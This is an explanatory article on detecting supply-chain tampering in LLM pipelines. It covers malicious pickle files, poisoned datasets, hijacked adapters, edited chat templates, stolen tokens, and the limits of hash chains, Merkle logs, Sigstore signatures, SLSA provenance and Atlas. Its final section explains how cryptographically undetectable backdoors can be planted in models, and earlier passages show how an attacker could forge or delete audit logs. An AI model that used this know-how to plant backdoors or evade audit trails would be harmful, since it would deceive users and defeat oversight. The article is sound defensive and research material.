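# Monitoring and auditing shared model-development platforms to detect supply-chain attacks on LLM applications

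## How language models are built on shared platforms, and where they can be tampered with

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Most organisations that offer an LLM application, such as a customer chatbot or a coding assistant, download a trained model, adjust it and build software around it rather than train one from scratch. Much of this work happens on shared development platforms, which are services where several people or organisations store, change and build models, datasets and code. Hugging Face is the best-known model hub, a public platform from which anyone can download models, and GitHub is the platform most commonly used for code.

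Building models on shared platforms exposes their users to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker alters a component that the victim obtains from someone else. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, count weights, datasets, software packages and container images among the third-party parts of a modern LLM system, and automated pipelines fetch most of them without anyone checking them. Plexal and GCSCC (2026), a British innovation company and a cyber security centre at Oxford University, found that organisations increasingly rely on components outside their direct control. This makes it hard to trace a component's provenance, which is its documented origin and the steps that produced it.

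The platforms keep records of changes. Defenders can monitor these records as they arrive to raise alerts, or audit stored records later to establish what happened. How much they can learn either way depends on which component the attacker tampered with.

### One model from download to deployment

A fictional team of six at a Welsh water company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about bills, leaks and meters. The team starts with a base model, a general-purpose model that another organisation has trained and published on Hugging Face.

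The model is stored in a repository, a folder for which the platform keeps every saved state, called a revision. The platform identifies each revision by a hash of its contents, so a change to any file produces a new identifier. Weights are too large for an ordinary version history, so the history stores a digest instead, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If an attacker swaps a five-gigabyte weights file, someone who later checks the history sees only that one 64-character string has replaced another, along with an account name, a time and whatever message the uploader typed.

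Members of the publisher's organisation who have write permission can change the repository directly. Outsiders can propose a change in a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects. Scripts and bots can do either by signing in with an access token, a secret string that stands in for a password. Anyone who copies the token gains all the permissions attached to it. An attacker may not need the real repository. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of risks for LLM applications, describes attackers who open an account that resembles a supplier's. It also gives a scenario in which the popular model WizardLM disappears and an attacker publishes a fake containing malware under the same name.

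One line of the water company's download script determines what its own records will show. If the line gives only the model's name, the team gets the newest revision each time the script runs, so next month's build may contain different weights from this month's. If the line also gives a revision identifier, the team gets the same files every time. Pinning a revision this way guards against later changes, but not against a model that was already bad when the team chose it.

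The base model comes as a safetensors file, which holds the model's weights and a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers. Loading the file copies the numbers into memory without executing any code from it. The repository may also contain Python files that define the model's architecture, which some models need. If a user tells the loading library to trust remote code, it will run those files.

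Next the team fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of the work it is supposed to do. The examples come from a dataset that four water companies maintain together, and some thirty people can add rows to it. Data is the easiest part of the chain to inspect, since a reviewer can open the new rows and read them. Inspection is harder when the rows only point to data stored elsewhere. OWASP's *Development-time threats* gives the example of LAION-400M, a dataset that stores images as web addresses. Whoever controls an address can change the image behind it without changing the digest of the address list, so detecting the swap requires a separate digest for each image.

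A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that turns data and code into a trained model or a published package. The water company's pipeline starts whenever someone merges a change. It fetches the base model, the data and a few dozen software packages, trains the model, and uploads the new weights with its own token. Its configuration is a file in a repository. Someone who can edit that file, or get code into one of the packages, can alter the finished model without touching the base model or the dataset, and the upload will still appear under the pipeline's legitimate name. The job log is the useful record here, provided the team set it up to record the revision of every input and the digest of every output. Comparing the new model's digest with the base model's won't reveal tampering, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights.

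The team then finds an adapter on the hub that improves answers in Welsh. An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model. The commonest kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

*W′ = W + s·B·A*

Here *s* is a scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Merging means computing *W′* once and saving it in place of *W*, so the adapter is no longer a separate object. The team can then recover the adapter's contribution, up to rounding, by subtracting *W* from *W′*, but only if it kept a copy of *W*.

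The adapter's author controls the adapter's repository, and so does anyone who later takes it over. The trade publication SC Media describes a developer deleting such a repository and someone else then claiming it and substituting a malicious adapter. Merging an adapter into a model leaves a job log, but OWASP points out that the serving programs vLLM and OpenLLM can also download an adapter and apply it to a model that is already running. In that case the build records contain no trace of the adapter, so the only place to look for it is the serving machine's log.

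This adapter is a pickle file. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Some of those instructions can import and call functions, so a pickle file can run code of its author's choosing on the machine that opens it, before anyone queries the model. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most common training library, restrict by default which functions a file may call, but older versions and other loaders remain in use.

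The fourth step is converting the model to GGUF, because the team wants to run the assistant on cheap hardware. GGUF is a format that packs the weights together with metadata, including the model's architecture, its vocabulary and usually a chat template. The template is a short piece of text with slots, and the serving program inserts each customer's message into it before passing the result to the model. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing any weights.

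Conversion also changes the file's bytes, so the new file's digest no longer matches the original's. The weights often change too, because converters commonly round them to save space. To check the result, the team would have to run the same version of the converter on the same input and compare the outputs. Many people use an online service or a bot to convert models instead, and OWASP lists a hijack of one such service, published by the security company HiddenLayer, among attacks that have happened.

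In the last step, deployment, the operations staff put the GGUF file into a container image with a serving program, a configuration file and a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). Any of these can change after the model has passed its tests. OWASP recommends taking checksums (digests, in effect) of the approved weights after training and comparing them before each deployment and at each update. The water company would need to take its checksum after the conversion, because earlier checksums won't match the converted file.

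### Four kinds of tampering

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach. A data adversary influences training or evaluation data, an adaptation adversary supplies adapters or updates, and a supply-chain adversary tampers with model files, tokenizers (the components that cut text into units) and packages. An insider already has privileged access. For someone reading records, sorting by the object that changed is more useful, because the object determines where the tampering leaves a trace. Sorting this way gives four kinds of tampering.

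Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer that loads it, though the model may still answer normally. Altered weights run no code, but they cause harm through what the model writes. PoisonGPT, a demonstration that OWASP cites, was a model whose parameters were edited directly to make it spread misinformation, and it was published on Hugging Face. Poisoned data produces a similar result less directly. The attacker adds or changes training examples, and the victim's own pipeline trains the model on them. This is one way to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The fourth kind of attack is a compromised pipeline or account, which lets the attacker make changes that look authorised. Attackers often use it to carry out one of the other three, so a single incident can belong in two rows of the table below.

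An edited chat template fits this scheme badly because it changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. But a digest of the whole GGUF file detects both template edits and altered weights, so it makes sense to put them in the same category.

| Kind of tampering | What the attacker changes | Record most likely to show it | How the record can still look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | A pickle file, or Python code stored beside the weights | A scanner's report on the file; process and network logs of the machine that loaded it | The scanner has no rule for that way of hiding code |
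| Altered weights | Numbers in a weights file or adapter; a chat template | A digest that differs from the approved one; a revision nobody can explain | The change came before anyone recorded an approved digest |
| Poisoned data | Rows in a dataset, or the content behind its links | The dataset's history, with the contributor's account; sometimes the training log | The rows read like honest ones, and the trained model's digest is correct |
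| Compromised pipeline or account | Pipeline configuration, a software package, a token or a permission | The audit log (who did what to which object, and when); job logs | The attacker acts under a legitimate name |

A scanner is a program that inspects files or repositories for signs of malicious content. Scanners work best on the first row, where there is code to find. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" and expects little from static inspection of them. That is a fair description of the second row, because nobody can identify harmful values by reading five gigabytes of numbers.

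The training log can sometimes reveal tampering. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* advises developers to monitor training loss, a running measure of the model's error, because anomalies may signal poisoned data or a backdoor. This could catch crude poisoning. But if an attacker adds fifty rows that resemble ordinary customer questions to the water companies' forty-thousand-row dataset, the average loss will hardly change, so a smooth loss curve is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

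Poisoned data also shows the limit of checking files against digests. The pipeline did produce those weights from that data, so every digest matches. A signature on the result would be valid too, because a signed attestation is a claim by a producer, and the user has to decide whether to trust that producer (Coalition for Secure AI, *Signing ML Artifacts*, 2026).

### What OWASP recommends

OWASP's 2025 list ranks supply chain third among ten risks and gives ten recommendations for it. The seventh is to "implement strict monitoring and auditing practices for collaborative model development environments", to prevent abuse and detect it quickly. In the 2023–24 edition, *LLM05* called for monitoring that covered vulnerability scans, unauthorised plugins and out-of-date components, which is mostly inventory-keeping, whereas the 2025 recommendation concerns what people do to each other's models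 in a shared space.

The recommendation is also very short, and doesn't list the events a team should log, how long to keep the logs or who should read them. Its one example, the HuggingFace SF_Convertbot Scanner, is a script for a single bot, which is a narrow illustration of such a broad duty. The neighbouring recommendations are somewhat more concrete. They call for a signed inventory of components, and for signatures and file hashes "to compensate for the lack of strong model provenance". They also suggest anomaly detection on models and data, with the caveat that these techniques are still emerging.

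Supply chain ranks fourth in the successor list, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison of the two editions by the security vendor Invicti, explains that a vote of practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight in the new ranking. The other quarter comes from a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Judging by the positions Invicti gives, the drop from third to fourth means little. Excessive agency, the risk of granting a model too many powers, rose from sixth to third and pushed supply chain down one place, with data and model poisoning still directly behind it. The rank is also not a reliable measure of danger, because a tampered model that nobody has noticed does not appear in a vulnerability database.

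Invicti reports that the supply-chain entry now includes "artifact-trust failure". An SC Media article produced with OWASP says the entry covers third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts that attackers could poison, tamper with or replace. Neither mentions the advice on collaborative environments, and the press announcement from OWASP (2026) doesn't mention supply-chain monitoring. These sources don't show whether the new edition keeps, sharpens or drops the seventh recommendation, so the 2025 wording is safer to work from.

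### Why a record can go unread

OWASP groups monitoring and auditing together, but they have different requirements. Monitoring requires someone to decide in advance what counts as unusual. OWASP suggests logging that would detect suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. That rule is sensible at a single company, but on a public hub, where contributors live in every time zone, it would produce constant false alarms, and people stop reading alerts that are nearly always wrong. Auditing doesn't need such a rule, because the investigator already has a reason to look. It needs complete records that still exist and that an attacker with administrator rights has not edited. Natanzi and Tang list abuse of the logs among the things an insider can do, so they recommend separation of duties alongside audit logs.

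Suppose that on a Friday evening in January someone uses a stolen token to replace the Welsh adapter. The hub's history records the account, the time and the new digest. On Monday the water company's pipeline fetches the newest revision, and its job log records the same digest. No alert goes out, because the two records are in separate systems, the account is the expected one, and adapters change often. In late March a customer complains about a strange answer, and an engineer compares the two logs and finds the substitution within an hour.

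The audit discovered the attack about ten weeks after the attacker got in, an interval called the dwell time. A simple monitoring rule that stops the build whenever an adapter's digest differs from the approved one would have caught the change on the Monday. It would also have stopped the build for every legitimate update until somebody had looked at the new file, which tempts teams to leave such rules switched off. If the company had deleted its job logs after thirty days, the engineer could still have seen in the hub's history that the adapter changed, but would have struggled to show which of the company's builds contained the changed version.

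## What an audit record can prove

The engineer who compared two logs in March assumed that nobody had edited them. An attacker with administrator rights on the hub could have rewritten the first, and an employee of the water company could have rewritten the second. Cryptography can let other people detect such edits, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook, and it can't stop someone with that much access from making them.

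### Digests and hash chains

The digests in the hub's history come from a hash function, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for files and logs, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody should be able to find two different inputs with the same digest, a property called collision resistance. Some older functions, such as MD5, no longer have this property. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification for protecting software from tampering) lists a threat in which an attacker prepares a malicious file with the same MD5 digest as a harmless one and swaps the two.

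A single digest of a whole log would reveal that something in it had changed. A hash chain also reveals where, because each entry gets a hash that covers the entry itself and everything before it. If *e_i* is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end, then

*h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)*

with *h_0* a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. The table applies this to four events in the life of the Welsh adapter, using invented hashes of four characters.

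| Entry | Event | Hash in the log | Hash after someone edits entry two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner uploads the adapter | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | A stolen token replaces the adapter | b940 | 2fa6 |
| 3 | The owner adds a licence file | e35d | 91c8 |
| 4 | The water company's pipeline downloads the adapter | 08af | d47b |

Say the thief later gains control of the log server and rewrites entry two so that it describes the owner correcting a typo. If he changes only the text, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 2fa6 at entry two, where the log has b940. He can overwrite b940 with 2fa6, but the hash of entry three depends on b940, so the mismatch moves to entry three. He has to replace the hashes of entries two, three and four. The log is then a valid hash chain, even though entry two is false.

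The forgery fails only if someone has kept an old hash where the thief can't reach it. If the hub had emailed e35d, the hash of entry three, to its users on the Sunday, they would find 91c8 in its place and could object. A copy of the first hash, 7c1e, wouldn't help because the edit doesn't change it. A hash published after the forgery wouldn't help either, so a hub that publishes its latest hash once a day gives an attacker up to a day to rewrite the newest entries. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the links between the remaining ones stay intact.

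*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tests a hash chain of this kind in a small Python library that records the steps of AI-assisted work. The test program edited a field, swapped two events, deleted an event or inserted a forged one, 500 times each, and verification flagged all 2,000 changes. Nakrani points out that this result follows from the chain's construction, so the test mainly checks the code for bugs. Recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, 93 times as long as the 0.24 for a plain Python list, but still trivial next to a model call that takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Verifying 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. At the measured recording speed, a forger could rebuild a chain of that length in a few seconds. Nakrani acknowledges that the library alone doesn't defend against someone who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain, and leaves publishing the latest hash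 elsewhere to future work.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking a hash chain can also take a lot of data. Someone who holds only the latest hash needs data about every later entry to confirm that the hash covers a particular one. Crosby and Wallach (2009) proposed using a tree instead in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They report that, for a log of 80 million events, the proof for one randomly chosen event could take up to 800 megabytes with a classic hash chain, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

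They built on the Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until a single hash remains, the root. Let *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* be the digests of the adapter's four log entries. Then

*AB = H(A || B)*, *CD = H(C || D)*, *root = H(AB || CD)*

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the tree with a given root. To prove entry two, the log's operator provides *A* and *CD*. The reader hashes entry two to get *B*, hashes *A* and *B* together to get *AB*, hashes *AB* and *CD* together, and compares the result with the root. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For 1,048,576 entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

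A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the four-entry root, *R4*, on Monday, and the log has seven entries by Friday. Under the rules that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out for public logs of website certificates, the new root is

*R7 = H(R4 || EFG)*

where *EFG* is the hash covering entries five to seven. (The actual rules also put a different byte in front of entries and pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.) The operator sends *EFG*, and the auditor computes the right-hand side and compares it with the root the log now advertises. If someone had edited entry two in the meantime, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and the operator would have to find a collision to make *R4* fit the new root. The auditor doesn't need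 to read a single entry. When the old size isn't a power of two the proof is longer, but it never exceeds log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one.

Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two trees. The operator could show the water company a tree that contains the malicious adapter and show everyone else a clean one, and every proof would be valid within its own tree. SLSA lists a similar threat for source code, in which an employee of a hosting service makes it send malicious source to one customer's build system and the normal version to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues concede that, for this reason, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

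The remedy is for readers to compare roots with each other. In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, whoever adds an event immediately sends the signed root to several auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. Newer logs rely on witnesses, outside parties who check each new root against the last one they saw and sign it only if the consistency proof holds. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If three of five witnesses must sign, two conflicting roots need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness wouldn't do. If only two of five must sign, both roots could be accepted without any witness signing both. The announcement of Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, a redesign of the public log that many open-source projects use for their signatures, lists built-in witnessing among the main changes.

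Unlike pinning a revision, checking a file's digest against a well-witnessed transparency log also shows the water company that other users who look up that version get the same digest. This makes it hard to send a bad copy to a single victim. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), by Trail of Bits, a security company that works on Sigstore, gives the Go programming language as an example. Go's tools check the digests of downloaded modules against such a log instead of trusting the first copy they receive.

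### What signatures and attestations claim

Logs preserve entries, and signatures help readers check who wrote them. A signer uses a private key to compute a signature from a file's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key signed those exact bytes. Its meaning depends on prior agreement, and could be "we made this" or "this passed our tests". An attestation states the meaning explicitly, and as SLSA explains, the signature on it then shows only who made the statement.

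Models usually consist of several files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing format signs a list of them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program computes a digest of every file in the bundle, which can include weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The program writes the digests into a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file. Swapping the configuration file therefore breaks verification, just as swapping the weights does. According to Maruseac and colleagues, verification establishes that the expected source published the model and that nobody has tampered with it since. Verification does not show how the publisher trained the model. Fields for training data, hardware and similar details were still only planned in mid-2025.

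Signers can use a company's own certificates, a key without a certificate, or Sigstore, a free signing service that replaces long-lived keys with logins. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, and the signing software creates a key pair for that signature. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the account. A record of the signature then goes into Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log. According to Trail of Bits, when an automated pipeline signs a package, the entry includes the workflow that started the signing and the identity of its repository.

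Anyone, including an attacker, can get a valid Sigstore signature, so the user has to specify whose signature to expect. The verification command in *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of its model-signing tool, takes both a claimed identity and an identity provider. A script that checks only whether *some* valid signature exists would accept a fake model signed by its forger. Timestamps in Rekor, Sigstore's log, are also less trustworthy than the order of its entries. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Rekor's operator could forge a timestamp much more easily over a short window than over the long term.

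SLSA provenance is an attestation of which platform built a file, from what source and by what process. SLSA's *Build* requirements have three levels. At level 1, the provenance exists but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it, so forging it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. At level 3, the platform also isolates jobs from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of user-defined build steps, so forging provenance requires exploiting a vulnerability that SLSA considers beyond most adversaries.

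Provenance helps only if the user knows what it should contain. Suppose an attacker copies the water company's training repository, alters the training script and runs it on the same build platform. The platform will correctly record that it built the model from the attacker's copy, and the signature will be valid. The company catches this only if its deployment script compares the source named in the provenance with the one the company expects.

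A model passes through several such steps, and in-toto, an older framework, covers the sequence. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes how a pipeline's owner can use in-toto to specify who should carry out each step and in what order, and how users can check signed records against that plan. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, in-toto also supplies the innermost layer of a model signature.

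| Record | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching digest | These are the same bytes that someone recorded earlier | Who recorded them, and whether they were sound |
| OpenSSF model signature | The holder of this key or account signed this set of files, and nobody has changed them since | How the signer made the model |
| Entry in Sigstore's log | Someone signed under this identity, and nobody can quietly remove the entry | Whether the identity's owner did it |
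| SLSA build provenance | This platform built the file from this source by this process (strong evidence only at level 3) | Whether the source and its dependencies were sound |
| in-toto records checked against a plan | The expected parties carried out the expected steps in the expected order | Whether each party did its step honestly |

The fourth row matters a lot for fine-tuned models because a file's SLSA level is independent of the levels of its dependencies. The water company could reach level 3 even if its base model has no provenance.

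### Atlas and the recording of a whole pipeline

Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, is designed to join these pieces into one record that runs from the data to the deployed model. Spoczynski and colleagues assume an adversary who wants to get a legitimate signature onto a tampered model. They assume that the cloud provider that runs the training, the hub that stores the files and the model's producer may be dishonest, but they trust the service that runs the log, the people who verify its records and the model's users.

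An attestation client, a program that runs inside the cloud provider's system, computes a digest of every dataset, model and other artifact that enters or leaves a pipeline. During data processing, it also records changes to the dataset and the preprocessing operations applied to it. During training, it records changes in the weights, the configuration and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). At the end of each operation, the client combines this information in a signed record, which Spoczynski and colleagues call a transformation attestation.

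The provider could falsify such a record if the client were an ordinary program on the provider's machine. Atlas therefore runs the pipeline in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware measures the software that starts inside the environment, so an outsider can check that the expected code ran. The environment also generates the key that signs the record.

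Each attestation contains the digests of its inputs' attestations, like a branching hash chain. If the water company used Atlas, the record for its fine-tuned model would include the digest of the record for the cleaned dataset, which would include the digest of the record for the raw data. Altering an early record would break every later one. The records go into an extended version of Rekor, together with "golden values", the known good digests of artifacts and system components. Atlas can keep a separate Merkle tree for each pipeline and embed the root of an upstream tree in the next one, so that a verifier has less to search.

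Before a pipeline uses an input, the verification service checks the signatures, compares the artifact with its golden value, and then checks that the recorded system and operations were the expected ones. It then follows the chain backwards as far as the verifier's policy requires. The prototype puts this service inside the client's own software because that was easier to implement, so a customer who distrusts the cloud provider would presumably want to run the checks elsewhere.

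Spoczynski and colleagues tested the Atlas prototype while fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, built on models of about two billion parameters. Atlas increased training time by less than 8 per cent in every test, mostly because of the time spent generating records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. They call these results preliminary and plan more extensive benchmarks. They based their security claims on the design and did not test the prototype against attacks, so the results don't show how often Atlas would detect an intruder.

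The hardware is the weakest part of the case for using Atlas on large models. The prototype relies on Intel's TDX, which protects work on the main processor, but large models train on graphics processors, often thousands of them. Spoczynski and colleagues call attestation for graphics processors and other accelerators an open challenge, and leave training across several protected machines to future work. They also assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing and power use). It seems fair to treat Atlas as evidence that a small pipeline can keep such records with little overhead.

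### Five attacks that leave the cryptography intact

An attacker's easiest way around hashes and signatures is to steal a valid credential. Fulcio accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity, so a thief with one gets a genuine certificate, and Rekor preserves the resulting entry like any other. Sigstore's *Threat Model* treats compromised login accounts as out of scope. It recommends two-factor authentication and a way for identity providers to revoke stolen accounts.

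It also advises signers to monitor the log for unauthorised use of their identity. The tool rekor-monitor, which Trail of Bits helped prepare for production use, automates this. If the Welsh adapter's owner had signed through Sigstore and run the tool, a thief using the owner's signing identity would have triggered an alert almost at once, about ten weeks before the customer complained. A thief who had only the hub token could not have signed the replacement, so a pipeline that refused unsigned adapters would have rejected it. Alerts work best for people who publish rarely, because a forty-first alert is easy to miss when a pipeline signs forty builds a day. At the end of 2025, owners still had to set up their own monitor, since a hosted service with email alerts was only a possible next step.

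Signing a false statement on entry also defeats the log, because hash chains and Merkle trees protect whatever is entered. A compromised training job could report that it used revision 12 of the water companies' dataset when it used the attacker's copy. The remedy is to prevent the party that might lie from writing the statement. From SLSA level 2 upwards, the build platform's control system writes the provenance, and the job running the customer's code can supply at most the digest of its output. Atlas applies the same idea with protected hardware. Someone else can also repeat the build and compare the results, though doing this for a training run raises mathematical problems. None of these measures helps against a producer who deliberately makes a harmful model and describes the process truthfully. SLSA leaves users to judge this risk from the producer's reputation and incentives.

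An inclusion proof can show that an entry is in the log, but no proof over the log can show that every event was recorded. The best remedy comes from website certificates. Laurie and colleagues intended that browsers and other clients would eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would force issuers to log everything. Sigstore's *Security Model* for Fulcio has the same rule for Fulcio's certificates, and a pipeline can likewise refuse models without provenance. The log's operator also can't quietly drop a submission it has accepted. Under the certificate rules, the operator returns a signed timestamp on acceptance, which is evidence against it if it later fails to produce an inclusion proof.

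Rejecting unlogged artifacts works only when somebody later tries to use them. It doesn't help when an intruder copies a private dataset or reads a token from a configuration file, because neither action leaves defenders an artifact to reject. They then depend on a second record outside the intruder's control, such as another machine's network logs.

In the fourth case, the attacker deletes the log before anyone has exported it. A root hash saved elsewhere would still prove how many entries the log once had, but nobody can reconstruct the entries from it. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent a hostile operator from destroying records it holds, and point to replication as the way to keep them available. So the company has to send entries to a separate system run by different administrators, and the delay in sending them determines how much it can lose. If exports run on the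 hour, an intruder who arrives at 2:05 and wipes the server at 2:50 may leave no trace on the separate system. Sending each entry as it occurs cuts the delay to seconds. But an intruder who takes over the machine can still control what it reports from then on, so only the earlier entries can be trusted. Provenance can also disappear. SLSA doesn't currently address a registry that stops serving provenance, or a producer who deletes the source revision behind a build, so users who may need these for an investigation should keep copies.

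A malicious insider can combine all four. SLSA gives the example of a repository administrator who switches off the rule requiring review, pushes a change and switches the rule back on. The code history then looks as if the rule had always applied, and any trace is in the audit log of settings. This is much harder to do alone if a second person must approve changes to the code, the settings and the list of expected sources. The separation of duties that Natanzi and Tang recommend would also deny the administrator access to the exported logs.

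Two insiders can defeat a two-person review rule by approving each other's changes. SLSA doesn't address collusion, reviewers who approve without reading, or careful reviewers who miss a well-disguised flaw. A producer can require more reviewers or more senior ones, with diminishing returns. The log still helps after such a failure if outsiders hold its old roots, because the two insiders can't later remove their names from the approval or blame a colleague. An investigator who finds one bad change can also use the log to list everything else they approved.

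## Mathematical limits on finding backdoors and re-checking training runs

A valid signature and an intact log can show who trained the water company's base model, but the model may still contain a backdoor. To check for one, the company could examine the model itself, or ask the supplier for a record of the training run and repeat parts of it. Cryptographers have proved that examining the model can't work for certain models, and forged records have passed the best-known method for checking training runs.

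### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) for loan applications. The model does well on the bank's test data. But the firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the firm's model from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition includes this limit because a tester with unlimited time could try every key.

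The proven guarantee depends on how much the tester can see. In the first case, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. The firm adds a mechanism that treats part of every input as a digital signature and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature without the private key, so a tester who lacks the key can't efficiently find even one input on which the tampered model and the original disagree. If one input in 2¹²⁸ carried a valid signature, a tester who tried a million random inputs a second for a year would have about one chance in 10²⁵ of hitting one. The result holds for classifiers from any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of modern cryptography already does.

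A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it. They prove that a backdoor can escape this second tester, who also has the training data, only for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. One such model, called Random Fourier Features, computes

*h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)) )*

where *x* is the input, *g_i* and *b_i* are random, and training adjusts only the *w_i*. The malicious firm draws the *g_i* from a distribution that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise. But for one secret vector *s*, every product *g_i·s* lies close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an input therefore shifts the angle inside every cosine by roughly an odd number of half-turns. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

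To tell these *g_i* from honestly generated noise, a tester would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to design encryption that should resist quantum computers. A similar proof covers networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. That proof assumes instead that it is hard to solve the sparse PCA problem, which is to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

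The firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client auditing the training records could verify every later calculation and still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The cosine backdoor has a practical weakness because the same *s* works on every input. If the bank obtained both an altered application and the original, it could subtract one from the other and recover the key.

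In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries. They compared the weights and behaviour of tampered and clean models and found no evidence of a detectable difference. This is consistent with the theorem, but a handful of statistical tests can't show that every efficient test would fail. They also didn't try to reproduce the link to lattice problems. Their more useful finding is that someone with ordinary scientific programming skills could build such a backdoor.

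### How far the theorems reach

The water company downloads the weights, so it is in the same position as the second tester. A language model has many layers, and training normally adjusts the weights in all of them. The 2022 theorems don't prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a model from someone who reads its weights. They also don't imply that every backdoor is hard to find. A careless attacker may leave traces, and only experiments can show how often detectors find them.

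Extending the proofs is difficult because proving that tampered weights look like honest ones requires knowing what honest weights look like. A formula describes random weights, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls describing trained weights an open problem. The paper's backdoor for modern networks got past weight-based defences in experiments, but its proof covers only an idealised setting.

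Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get round the problem by comparing the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original. They add random noise to the weights of a trained image classifier, which leaves its answers unchanged if the classifier decides by a clear enough margin. They then prove that distinguishing this noisy model from one with both noise and a backdoor is at least as hard as sparse PCA. An auditor who had the original weights would see that someone had changed them, but couldn't tell whether the change was only noise. The backdoored classifiers also lost up to about eight percentage points of accuracy, which a user who knew the original's score might notice.

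Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks and prove a stronger kind of hiding. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling the tampered model from an honest one. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. The price is a list of conditions on the network:

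- Its first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses the input.
- Its later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- Its inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Text meets the last condition, since a tokenizer turns it into whole numbers, but ordinary language models don't start with a frozen random compression.

Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 cosine construction, arguing that someone without the key can efficiently find more effective changes to an input than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that using their key requires much smaller changes than exploiting naturally occurring weaknesses does. If Bogdanov and colleagues are right, the 2022 result shows that a trainer can hide a key, but the key gives its holder no power that others lack.

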